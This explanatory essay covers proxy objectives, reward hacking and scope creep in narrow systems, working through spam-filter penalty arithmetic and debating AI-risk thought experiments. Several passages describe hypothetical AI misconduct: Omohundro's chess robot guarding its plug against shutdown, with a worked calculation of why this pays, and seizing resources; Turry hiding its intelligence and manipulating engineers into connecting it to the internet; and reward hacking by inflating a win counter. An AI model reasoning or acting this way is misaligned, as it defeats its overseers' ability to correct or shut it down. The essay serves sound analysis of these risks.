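# Proxy objectives and scope creep in narrow automated systems

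## What a proxy objective is, and what counts as leaving a system's scope

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective, which is what the owners of an automated system actually want. A pricing program may be designed to increase revenue per customer, a chess engine to increase its estimated chance of winning, and a spam filter to reduce the junk mail that reaches an inbox. Owners rarely write down the true objective in full because most of it seems obvious. For example, the shop also wants its customers to come back, and the owner of the inbox still wants to receive emails from the bank.

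All of these programs are narrow systems, meaning that each does one task with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. The spam filter takes in a message and either delivers it or blocks it. By contrast, under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

A system's scope is the task, actions and effects its owners intended. The nearest term in the AI Act is "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Scope creep is any widening of a system's actions, effects or uses beyond its scope.

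Opinions differ widely on how much harm a narrow system can cause. The European Commission gives spam filters as an example of AI with minimal or no risk, while Elon Musk once imagined a program that would get rid of people to stop spam. A spam filter is simple enough that arithmetic can settle part of the question.

### A spam filter in numbers

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 400 of them spam and 600 wanted. The owner asks for less spam, and a programmer turns this request into a score, the number of spam messages the filter delivers, where lower is better. The programmer then runs an optimiser, a program that tries many candidate filters and keeps the one that scores best. The candidates it can try are its search space, and how thoroughly it searches them is usually called optimisation pressure.

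One candidate filter blocks every message. It delivers no spam, so it gets a perfect score of zero, but it loses all 600 wanted messages. A flawless filter, which blocked the 400 spam messages and delivered the 600 wanted ones, would get the same score because the score gives no credit for delivering wanted messages. Flawless filters are rare, and a more realistic one might catch 380 of the spam messages and lose two wanted ones. It would score 20 and rank behind the filter that blocks everything.

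The repair is to charge for lost mail:

cost = (spam messages delivered) + λ × (wanted messages blocked)

λ is the number of delivered spam messages that the owner considers as bad as one lost letter. The table shows how bad each of three options is at four values of λ.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0 | 600 | 5,400 | 599,400 |
| Realistic filter | 20 | 22 | 38 | 2,018 |
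| No filter | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Even a small penalty, with λ above about 0.03, makes the realistic filter better than the one that blocks everything. Above λ = 190, the two lost letters outweigh the 380 spam messages caught, and the owner is better off with no filter.

The three penalties in the table come from *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues. Their filter used the words in a message to estimate the probability p that it was spam. The expected penalty is λ(1 − p) for blocking the message and p for delivering it, so the filter minimizes the penalty by blocking whenever p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is therefore 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.9 for λ = 9 and 0.999 for λ = 999. If losing legitimate mail carries no penalty (λ = 0), the threshold is zero, and the same rule correctly minimizes the penalty by blocking every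 message that has any chance of being spam.

On a test collection of 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam, the best version of the filter cut the total weighted error to less than a fifth of its no-filter level when λ was 1, and to about a quarter when λ was 9. At λ = 999, the filter did better than no filter at only one setting for the number of words it considered, because losing one legitimate message counts as 999 errors, more than letting through all 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted the messages it blocked. Weaker filters fail at lower values of λ. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, the spam patterns that came with Microsoft's Outlook did worse than no filter at λ = 9.

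Somebody still has to choose λ. Fawcett, in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, assumes that losing a wanted message is usually far worse than letting spam through. He cites Ken Schneider, of the filtering company Brightmail, who argued that losing even a little wanted mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users then have to search the spam folder. The repaired score is a much better proxy than the original, but it is still a proxy, because any single λ gives the same weight to losing a newsletter and losing a job offer.

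The email filter that blocks every message does damage and fails badly at its task, but it stays within its scope. It is permitted to deliver or block each incoming message, and it does nothing else.

### Misspecification, bugs and poor accuracy

The original score is misspecified, meaning that this proxy differs from the true objective in a way that can change which behaviour scores best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the term slightly more widely, counting a reward as misspecified whenever it does not preserve the true objective's ranking of the options. The spam score is misspecified under both definitions because it ranks the filter that blocks everything above the realistic filter, which the owner prefers.

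A score that leaves something out does not always rank a worse result above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it can tie results the owner values differently, or rank one result above another when the owner values them equally, but it never reverses the owner's preference. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "hackable" when at least one such reversal exists among the available behaviours, whether or not any optimiser ever finds it. Their theorems show how demanding it is to avoid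 every reversal.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when a system scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe it as an easy solution that "formally maximizes" the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Blocking all mail is about the simplest example. Reward hacking requires neither a break-in nor a motive, though the word "hacking" suggests both.

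Misspecification differs from two more ordinary kinds of failure, coding bugs and poor accuracy, and each needs a different repair. If a programmer types a "less than" sign where a "greater than" sign belongs, the filter delivers spam and blocks legitimate mail until someone corrects the line. Poor accuracy can occur even when the score and the code are correct. The wanted mail in the test collection came from a mailing list for linguists, so a filter trained on it might well block a legitimate letter about a mortgage. That filter needs more varied examples or a better method of learning from them.

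More data would not fix the score that ignores lost mail. Amodei and colleagues use this as the test for a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard for systems such as automated driving, similarly distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance, and leaves faults to a separate series of standards.

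A user who does not receive a letter cannot tell whether the cause was a typing error, too few examples or a badly chosen λ. Overall accuracy does not help much either, and Fawcett calls it a misleading way to judge a spam filter. A filter that makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 messages is 98 per cent accurate whether it delivered 20 advertisements or lost 20 letters.

The best-known statement of the underlying problem comes from economics. Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied that wording in 1997. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a paper on British monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics will usually break down once somebody relies on it "for control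 purposes". He was discussing monetary targets, and he described the remark as a throwaway, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

In Goodhart's case, banks and borrowers can change their behaviour in response to a monetary target, which weakens the relationship the central bank relied on. The spam example involves no such response. The optimiser selects a candidate that delivers little spam but does not produce a useful inbox.

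### Three kinds of scope creep

A system can go beyond its scope through the outside effects of permitted actions, through channels its designers did not model, or through new uses people find for it.

A spam filter can do only what its owner permits and still create work for people who never asked for a filter. Androutsopoulos and colleagues consider a filter that returns each blocked message instead of deleting it, and asks the sender to send it again to a private address. The sender must also solve a small riddle meant to defeat automatic replies, such as naming the capital of France in the subject line. Because a wrongly blocked message then does the recipient less harm, they consider λ = 9 reasonable, which means that blocking a legitimate message counts as nine times as bad as letting a spam message through. That value also allows for the sender's extra work, and they note that λ =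 1 may be acceptable if the recipient does not care about that work.

Amodei and colleagues call such results negative side effects. Their example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room may hold many other breakable things, and it may not be feasible to list them all. A score that covers only one part of the surroundings doesn't count damage to the rest. How much this matters depends on what the system can affect, and a filter that can only deliver or block can affect far less than a robot in a furnished room.

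**Unmodelled channels.** An optimiser selects candidates by score alone, so it will keep one that scores well by a route its designers did not expect. For example, the server for the linguists' mailing list added its own text to messages, and the researchers removed this text before training their spam filter. If they had left it in, it would have marked the wanted messages but not the spam. The training procedure picks out the words that best separate the two, so it would probably have picked words from the added text. The filter would then have scored very well on the test collection but failed in an ordinary inbox, where messages from friends do not contain that text.

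This example is hypothetical and fairly mild, since the filter would still only have sorted mail. Skalse and colleagues mention a stranger case involving an evolved circuit, which is one designed by a program that varies candidates and keeps the better ones. The circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillating signal, so its actual inputs included something nobody had listed as an input. This challenges the idea of a narrow system more seriously than bounced mail does, because that idea depends on knowing what the inputs and outputs are.

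A system can also leave its scope through **function creep**, when people use it or its data for purposes it was not built for, or give it new permissions. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which an employer then uses to track attendance or check who is wearing a face mask. People can make such changes without an optimiser having found anything. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, applies the term to criminal records that feed automated background checks. Here the data moves to a new use, and the original system may not change.

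Regulators have partly provided for this. In the AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The ISO standard also includes foreseeable misuse, but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Kornweitz objects to treating changes of use as exceptions, arguing that people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. If that is right, the scope owners announce at the start is a poor guide to how they will later use the system.

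Much of the dispute about narrow systems comes from treating these three as one. The radio circuit is evidence about unmodelled channels, but it does not show that a mail filter will acquire new powers. That a filter can only deliver or block mail is a good reply to that fear, but it does not address bounced mail, where the permitted action itself causes the trouble. Neither point has much bearing on the employer with the access system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related point about catastrophic risk: misaligned systems, harmful human use and organisational failure need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards.

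The remedies differ in the small cases too. The owner of the filter can stop returning blocked mail, or lower the filter's score when it takes up senders' time. Researchers can remove the server's text from their examples. Stopping an employer from reading the attendance records requires a rule about who may use them and somebody to enforce it, because changing a score won't prevent it. Real cases can involve more than one kind of problem. If an owner lets a mail filter send replies, the owner has widened its scope, and the extra work for senders results from both that decision and the filter's score.

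## The view that narrow systems illustrate a general danger

Some writers on AI risk use simple machines with routine jobs to explain how a far more capable system could do great damage. Their best-known examples are an imaginary chess robot, spam filter, handwriting machine and paperclip maker. In each, a goal that sounds harmless leaves out most of what people care about, and a capable enough machine can better achieve the goal by damaging some of what was left out. Each author also says how capable the machine has to be, a detail that is easily lost in retellings.

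### The chess robot

The chess robot comes from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). Omohundro opens the paper by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answers that the robot "will indeed be dangerous unless it is designed very carefully". *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes this opening. Omohundro gave a ten-minute version of the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript. An earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro replied that even those could do harm.

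Omohundro begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking whichever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish it. The phrase "in the world" matters because a chess program on a phone chooses among legal moves, while his robot chooses among all the actions its body and connections allow. The robot also needs a model that predicts the consequences of each action. Its goal is to win games, and it prefers whichever action leads to the most wins.

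A robot built to win games can have a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it wins no games while unplugged. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot would win six games a day for 1,000 days, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it for good before the first game. If it does nothing about this, its expected total is 0.9 × 6,000 = 5,400 wins. If it spends the first day putting the plug out of reach, it gives up six wins, but its expected total rises to 5,994. Guarding the plug is better by 594 wins, and it remains better as long as the chance of unplugging is above one in a thousand. The designer could reverse the result by deducting more than 594 wins from the robot's score for interfering with its owner.

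Most of that advantage comes from the long series of future games. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) makes the more modest claim that a program whose only purpose is to win the current game has a reason to stay on until that game ends.

A game-playing robot could benefit from copying itself, because two robots can play more games than one and a copy in another building would survive a fire in the first. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later article by Omohundro, notes that the benefit depends on how the designer worded the goal. If only the original robot's wins count, a copy is useful mainly as a helper.

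**Gaining resources.** More computing power allows a deeper search for good moves, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that the robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. He puts the cause in one clause: "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". (A utility function is a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.)

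The robot would also resist an owner who tried to make it play both chess and checkers, because checkers would take time away from chess. Omohundro calls these instrumental subgoals "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

A real program's preferences might be too inconsistent for it to follow its goal this closely. Omohundro's answer relies on self-improvement. He imagines somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive between the cities forever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Economic theory shows that an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it were maximizing a single utility function. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove these inconsistencies, including ones that nobody has yet exploited, and so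 would pursue its goal more and more consistently.

The talk also describes a different failure, ordinary reward hacking. The robot will store a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly and stop playing chess. Omohundro says that a goal written in terms of real events, such as actual games won, avoids this problem. The other problems remain. A robot whose goal is to win actual games has just as much reason to guard the plug, because the goal still leaves out everything except chess.

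Omohundro applies the conclusion to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". He gives no measure of sufficient power, but he says the reasoning requires at least some ability to "model the future effects of its actions". *The Veto Variable* makes this requirement its main point, arguing that two systems with identical goals can differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one can model its surroundings, including the people who control it. On this account, an owner can learn very little about the risk from the goal alone.

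### The spam filter, the handwriting machine and the paperclip maker

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, introduced the spam filter to this debate on 8 October 2014, at a *Vanity Fair* event in San Francisco. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* gives the fuller version of his remarks. Musk was describing a "super intelligent machine", particularly one "engaged in recursive self-improvement", meaning that each improved version improves itself further. If the machine's goal were just to get rid of spam, he said, it might determine that the best way to do so was to get rid of humans. The crowd laughed, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk*.

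Geier (2014) reported the remark in *Fortune* under the headline *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. The article quotes the words about self-improvement, but the headline places the danger in the reader's existing spam filter, which shares a goal with the machine Musk described but very little else.

Even the repaired spam score, which penalizes lost mail, shows how such a goal could go wrong. If nobody is left to write email, the filter delivers no spam and blocks no wanted messages, so the total penalty is zero whatever the value of λ. A flawless filter would also have a penalty of zero, so minimizing the score doesn't require anything drastic. But an empty world scores as well as a flawless filter and better than a merely good one, because the score penalizes wanted messages that the filter blocks but not messages that nobody is alive to write.

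Tim Urban's 2015 story on the blog Wait But Why follows a machine from a narrow job to catastrophe. Turry is a robotic arm owned by Robotica, a 15-person company that hopes to sell it to firms that want people to open their advertising. Turry practises writing the same short note, which tells customers that Robotica loves them. After each attempt, it photographs the note and compares it with thousands of handwriting samples, and a close enough match earns a rating of GOOD. Its programmed goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep finding ways to improve. Neither the rating nor the goal gives any weight to customers' welfare.

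The engineers widen Turry's access themselves. They have already given it code for improving itself, a speech module, and articles and books for learning English. When they ask what else would help, Turry requests a larger library of casual English. Company rules forbid connecting a self-learning system to the internet, but the engineers connect Turry for an hour because competitors are close behind and they believe it is still far below human intelligence. A month later, everyone on Earth dies within a day, and Turry goes on to cover the planet with stacks of notes.

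Urban later reveals that Turry was already superintelligent when it made the request. It had concealed this, predicted how the engineers would argue among themselves, and asked for something they would grant. The connection first appears to be function creep, an ordinary lapse under commercial pressure that could happen with any software, but this detail makes it also a step in Turry's plan. Only the deaths require a superintelligent machine. Urban writes that Turry harmed nobody before its "takeoff", the rise to superintelligence, and that it is easy to build a narrow system that stays friendly. Turry had also stopped being narrow before anyone connected it, since a machine that listens, reads and rewrites its own code no longer has a fixed set of inputs and outputs.

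The paperclip maker is older than the other three and even further from a narrow system. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, perhaps because well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories, then does the same to growing parts of space, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence confined to a single computer with only a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it, which is close to what Turry does.

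He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He writes that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it is smart only within chess. In the abstract, he describes the ethical issues raised by superintelligence as "quite distinct" from those raised by current automation. The paper does not suggest that a machine in an ordinary paperclip factory would behave like this.

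### Four conditions

None of these authors sets the argument out as a list, but all four examples fit the same one. A system is liable to damage something people care about when:

1. its proxy omits that thing;
2. it optimises hard, so that it is likely to settle on whatever scores best;
3. some of its available actions raise the score at the expense of what the proxy omits;
4. it can find those actions, by foresight or by trial and error.

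The conditions apply to each harm separately, so a system can meet all four for a small harm but only one or two for a large one.

| System and harm | Proxy omits it? | Optimises hard? | Actions can reach it? | Can find those actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter with no charge for lost mail; wanted letters disappear | Yes | Hard enough | Yes | Yes, by trial and error |
| Ordinary spam filter; the people who send spam come to harm | Yes | Only in training | No | No |
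| Ordinary chess engine; the owner cannot close the program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Omohundro's chess robot; the owner cannot unplug it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by foresight |
| Bostrom's paperclip maker; people lose the Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by foresight |

The first row describes the filter that blocks every message. It takes very little optimisation to produce this filter, because blocking everything is among the simplest candidates an optimiser could try, and the program that trains the filter needs no understanding of mail. So the argument correctly predicts a real failure in an ordinary program.

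The same kind of filter lacks what it would need to cause the harm Musk described. Most of its optimisation happens in training. Once in use, it only applies its threshold to each message and does no search. Its two actions can hurt somebody, for example by blocking a hospital's letter, but neither lets it act against the people who send spam. It would not learn a way to do so by trial and error, because nobody trains a filter by letting it attempt such things and scoring the results.

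A chess engine optimises much harder than a spam filter and examines enormous numbers of positions before it moves. Its proxy omits everything outside the game, including the cost of electricity and the owner's need for sleep. But its only output is a legal move, and its model contains only pieces and squares. No position on the board represents the owner closing the program, so the engine cannot count this as a loss and never compares 5,400 wins with 5,994. Broersen's *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a similar objection, that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space.

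Trial and error depends on repeated attempts. It can easily produce a filter that loses mail, or exploit a physical effect that the designers had not considered, as happened with the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals. It is poorly suited to finding a catastrophic action, because a catastrophe allows no second attempt unless somebody has built a realistic simulation to practise in. A system with foresight can choose an action that nobody has tried. This is why Omohundro's argument requires a system that models consequences, and why Musk, Urban and Bostrom all make their machines superintelligent.

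Supporters of the view can accept all of this and still have a strong argument. The first two conditions are common in everyday software, since nearly every proxy omits something and the software is built to optimise. A chess engine is harmless because it has few actions and a small model, not because anybody has specified a good goal for it. Owners have ordinary commercial reasons to extend both the actions and the model. A mail program that can reply, book appointments and look up the sender is worth more than one that can only block mail, and it does those jobs better if it can predict what people will do.

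Making a system more capable would not necessarily correct omissions in its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, that a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. If that is right, a designer who improves a system's planning without changing its proxy makes the third and fourth conditions easier to meet and does nothing about the first. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different goals will share subgoals such as staying in operation.

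### Illustration, prediction and evidence

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says he chose chess as his illustration because it is "simple to understand and seems harmless". *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) gives similar reasons for using paperclips: nobody is likely to build such a machine, and the goal carries little emotional weight compared with curing cancer or winning wars. If the machine's goal were to win wars, a reader could blame the goal itself, but with paperclips the only things to blame are what the goal leaves out and how capably the machine pursues it.

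The same choice shows that the argument does not depend on malice. Urban compares Turry's attitude toward humanity to a person's attitude toward their hair at the barber's. Turry does not hate anyone, and its job never changes.

An illustration can illustrate a general danger well even if its story is absurd. Kaufman (2017), in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, finds such examples silly, though he doubts that Bostrom meant the paperclips to be realistic. Bostrom calls his paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. Self-Aware Systems, the website of Omohundro's company, describes the chess robot as a "simple thought experiment" and adds that today's technology is mostly preprogrammed. To refute the illustration, an objector has to find a faulty step in the reasoning. It is not enough to point out that no real chess program behaves like this, because the reasoning does not imply that one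 would.

A prediction about how an actual system will behave depends on the conditions for that behavior being met. Omohundro has made both predictions and conditional claims. In the 2008 talk, he said the robot "will resist being turned off". By 2016, he was arguing that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then you "should try" to prevent it. The later claim is about what would serve a goal, and it is hard to dispute. To make it a forecast, one must add that the system will detect the opportunity, that nothing else in its design will stop it, and that it follows its goal closely enough to act. People often fail to meet the last condition. Many know that more money would help with their plans and still turn down the better-paid job.

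Omohundro and Bostrom both acknowledge that the forecast also depends on what designers do. Omohundro says the drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning goals with human values was extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. Bostrom's paperclip disaster requires a big mistake, and he recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care, partly because it could help against other dangers.

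Evidence is an observation that could have come out differently. Thought experiments cannot supply it, because their writers choose the outcome, as Urban did with Turry's story. The story may give readers a new argument for worrying, but it gives them no new facts about machines. The four examples therefore cannot show how often real systems meet the conditions, or how often harm follows when they do.

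Ordinary narrow systems provide limited evidence for either side. Owners have shut down millions of chess engines without resistance, but this does not count against the argument, which implies the same result because a chess engine fails the third and fourth conditions. For the same reason, a filter that loses mail does not support a forecast about superintelligence. It confirms that an optimiser will exploit an omission within its reach, but does not show what happens as that reach grows.

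Better tests need systems that come closer to meeting all four conditions. For most of the argument's history, as Chin notes, there were no such systems to test it on, and researchers have only recently begun to test it on language-model agents, including some set to play chess. An agent's behavior would count against Omohundro's forecast if the agent could foresee a shutdown, could prevent it and would have scored better by doing so, but still let its owner switch it off without having been trained or instructed to.

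## The view that ordinary programs stay within their task

Many critics see no need to wait for such tests because they think the argument about chess robots and paperclip makers contains a mistake that anyone can find by considering how ordinary programs work and how engineers behave. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, complain that this kind of scepticism gets extensive media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. Several of the sharpest objections are in blog posts.

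### Goals that exist only inside chess

On the blog of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, Broersen takes Omohundro to mean that even simple chess algorithms are dangerous and only need the right opportunity. He replies that programmers define a chess program's search space, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. For such a program, winning means reaching certain positions on the board. Robbing a bank is not a chess move, so the goal gives it no value. More computing power only lets the program examine more chess positions. Broersen concludes that it is impossible "by definition" for a chess program to adopt the tactics Omohundro describes.

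Route planners work the same way. A good one searches thoroughly and finds a way around a closed road, but it searches only the roads on its map. Running it on a faster computer will not make it try to get new roads built.

Broersen expects his opponents to answer that a programmer could add actions from outside the game. He says this answer assumes what they have to prove. He writes that if people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

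The best reply is that Omohundro's argument was always about machines that can act outside the game. His chess robot chooses among actions in the world and can predict their effects, so he and Broersen are partly discussing different machines. They agree about the kind Omohundro has in mind, since Broersen expects a chess algorithm with outside actions to find the tactics Omohundro describes. Including those actions begs the question if Omohundro is trying to show that chess programs turn into bank robbers, but not if his point is that a harmless-sounding goal fails to make a powerful machine harmless. Broersen's drone is a good example of the second point, because its only goal is to win at chess.

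Omohundro did encourage the first reading. He told his audience in Memphis that the argument covered "all the systems we have discussed at this conference" once they became powerful enough, and added that a self-improving system would treat any barrier around its own code as a problem to solve. Broersen's objection to this last claim is strong, because a program can work around a barrier on purpose only if its model includes the barrier, and a model made of pieces and squares does not include an operating system. The talk does not explain how a program confined to chess would acquire a larger model.

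But Broersen's "by definition" is also too strong. A program's definition describes what the programmers intended, but the running program is a physical process that may have other inputs and effects, as with the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals. His objection rules out a chess program deliberately planning a robbery, because a chess program doesn't meet the third and fourth conditions for that harm, but it cannot rule out every effect outside the game.

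### From a thermostat to a mining empire

In 2016 Omohundro wrote that the drives he describes apply to "any system which is trying to accomplish something", including committees, insect hives and bacteria. If bacteria qualify, a thermostat might too, yet nobody expects a thermostat to resist being unplugged. This suggests that having a goal in the loose sense that a thermostat does is not enough to produce these drives.

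In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) makes the point with a series of machines. The first is a thermostat, the next has a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, and another controls the windows intelligently. The last machine takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and "building a vast mining empire". The machines all have the same target temperature but differ in how many options they consider and how consistently they take the best one.

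The far end approximates a utility maximizer, which always does whatever its beliefs imply will best serve a single utility function. Grace notes that no physical machine can fully meet this description because the calculations are intractable. She uses "pseudo-agent" for anything, including a person, that pushes toward a goal without fully meeting the description. A weak pseudo-agent makes some outcome much more likely but does not look for new ways to achieve it or try to make itself more consistent.

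She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would never discover that locking the children out keeps the house tidier, because it doesn't search for ways to make the house tidy. Its designers did that searching when they chose the reflexes. The robot therefore fails the second condition, that a system optimises hard, even though people would naturally describe it as trying to tidy up.

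Omohundro answered such cases by arguing that a self-improving system would remove its own inconsistencies. Grace doubts that this always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now prefers bananas to oranges, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still run in a circle. Grace thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but she argues that how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and how much consistency a disaster would require, are empirical questions. The reflex robot may face no such pressure, since it has no reflex for examining its own design.

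Buyers might not want a strict maximizer, the machine at the far end of the series. They want one that can take an objective and work out the steps, because this saves them the planning. But if strict maximizers tend to cause disasters, weaker versions should cause smaller problems that customers notice. Grace compares this to employers who would rather hire people who follow rules than people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects demand to settle somewhere in the middle of the series. Even that is probably further along than is best for society, because some side effects harm people other than the buyer.

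Nobody has shown where in the series the danger begins, which weakens this objection. Grace writes that people may not be very far along it and are "already alarming". An owner also has no obvious place to stop, since a thermostat that opens windows saves money and one that can order insulation may save more. The goal an owner sets can matter as much as the machine's place in the series. Grace notes that even a true maximizer might have little reason to control everything if its goal is easily satisfied or concerns only the near future. For example, a machine told to keep one room warm until morning has much less reason to start mining than one told to keep it warm forever.

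### Can a specialised machine acquire broader goals?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a specialised machine cannot move along Grace's series without its owner's help. They use a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent's desires set its goals and its beliefs guide it towards them. On this account, better beliefs make a goal easier to reach but do not give the machine a goal.

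They are willing to say that a machine has desires whenever this helps to predict its behaviour. Even a thermostat has a desire in this sense, but an extremely specific one. Its instruction is to turn on the air conditioning when its thermometer shows a certain reading, not to make the room comfortable. So it turns on the air conditioning in a cool room if sunlight falls on the thermometer, and it never closes the blinds.

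Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it leads to a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, has a much less productive desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which can lead only to desires about moves. If it instead wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. A desire to maximize the number of paperclips is also very productive, so Jebari and Lundborg accept that a machine with this desire could decide to eliminate people who got in its way. They deny that AlphaZero could become such a machine by improving itself, because unproductive desires cannot produce more productive ones.

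One objection, credited to Linda Linsefors, is that machines acting in the physical world, unlike board-game programs, might go beyond their task. A robot lawn mower that found sticks in its way might decide to remove the tree they fell from. The reply is that people read such general aims into simple machines. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, appears to be trying to clean the room, but its actual instructions are closer to turning at a random angle after a bump. Those instructions alone don't give a machine any goal involving sticks, or even dirt.

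Jebari and Lundborg's argument is weakest on the origin of the first desire. AlphaZero had no desire to win at chess before training, when an optimiser adjusted the program until it played well. Training on a broad enough range of tasks could presumably produce broader desires in the same way. Jebari and Lundborg can reply that training is an outside influence, and they explicitly allow a programmer or natural selection to add desires. But then whether a machine acquires broad goals by itself or from outside depends on whether the optimiser counts as part of the machine, and the owner ends up with the same machine in either case.

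Jebari and Lundborg also describe a case that their argument does not exclude. Iron Ore AI has a productive desire from the start, to produce pig iron from iron ore, but it knows so little that its makers mistake it for a specialised machine. As it learns more, it discovers that there is ore under people's homes. Turry, the handwriting machine, fits this description well. Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build something so sophisticated by mistake, but they leave the full case for this to other work. Their argument is most convincing for a program that has finished training or continues to learn only about chess, since such a program won't take up other tasks.

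### Understanding an instruction and following it

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the opposite objection to the stories, arguing that the machines in them are too clever to behave so stupidly. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he considers an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on people who can design an all-powerful AI but hand it control without testing it, and on an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker regards interpreting a speaker's intentions in context as part of intelligence, so a machine that could not do it would not be intelligent enough to carry out the rest of the plot.

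*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) develops this into a charge of contradiction. The title refers to an imaginary AI that is told to maximize human happiness and puts everyone on a drug drip. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling this AI that its reasoning can go wrong, that its design may contain errors, and that the drip plan is an example. For the story to continue, the AI must reply that it doesn't care. Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know its conclusions are fallible, so it could not consistently treat this one as beyond question. He calls the assumption that it would do so the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argues that Omohundro's drives depend on it too. He thinks a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to give more weight to context, as human minds do.

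The standard reply is that understanding an intention is different from having a goal of fulfilling it. Suppose the programmer of the spam filter described earlier adds a component that predicts perfectly which messages the owner wants. If the score still counts only delivered spam (λ = 0), blocking everything scores as well as making no mistakes, so the score gives the program no reason to use the predictions. If the score also included any positive penalty for lost mail, the same component would produce a flawless filter.

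Loosemore's contradiction disappears in the same way. A machine can accept that it may be wrong about how to maximize happiness, as its program defines happiness, without concluding that it should adopt a different definition. If it learned that the programmers meant something else, it would have learned a fact about the programmers, which need not change its goal. Pinker's essay explains that intelligent machines need not want to dominate anybody because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, they need not want to do what people mean.

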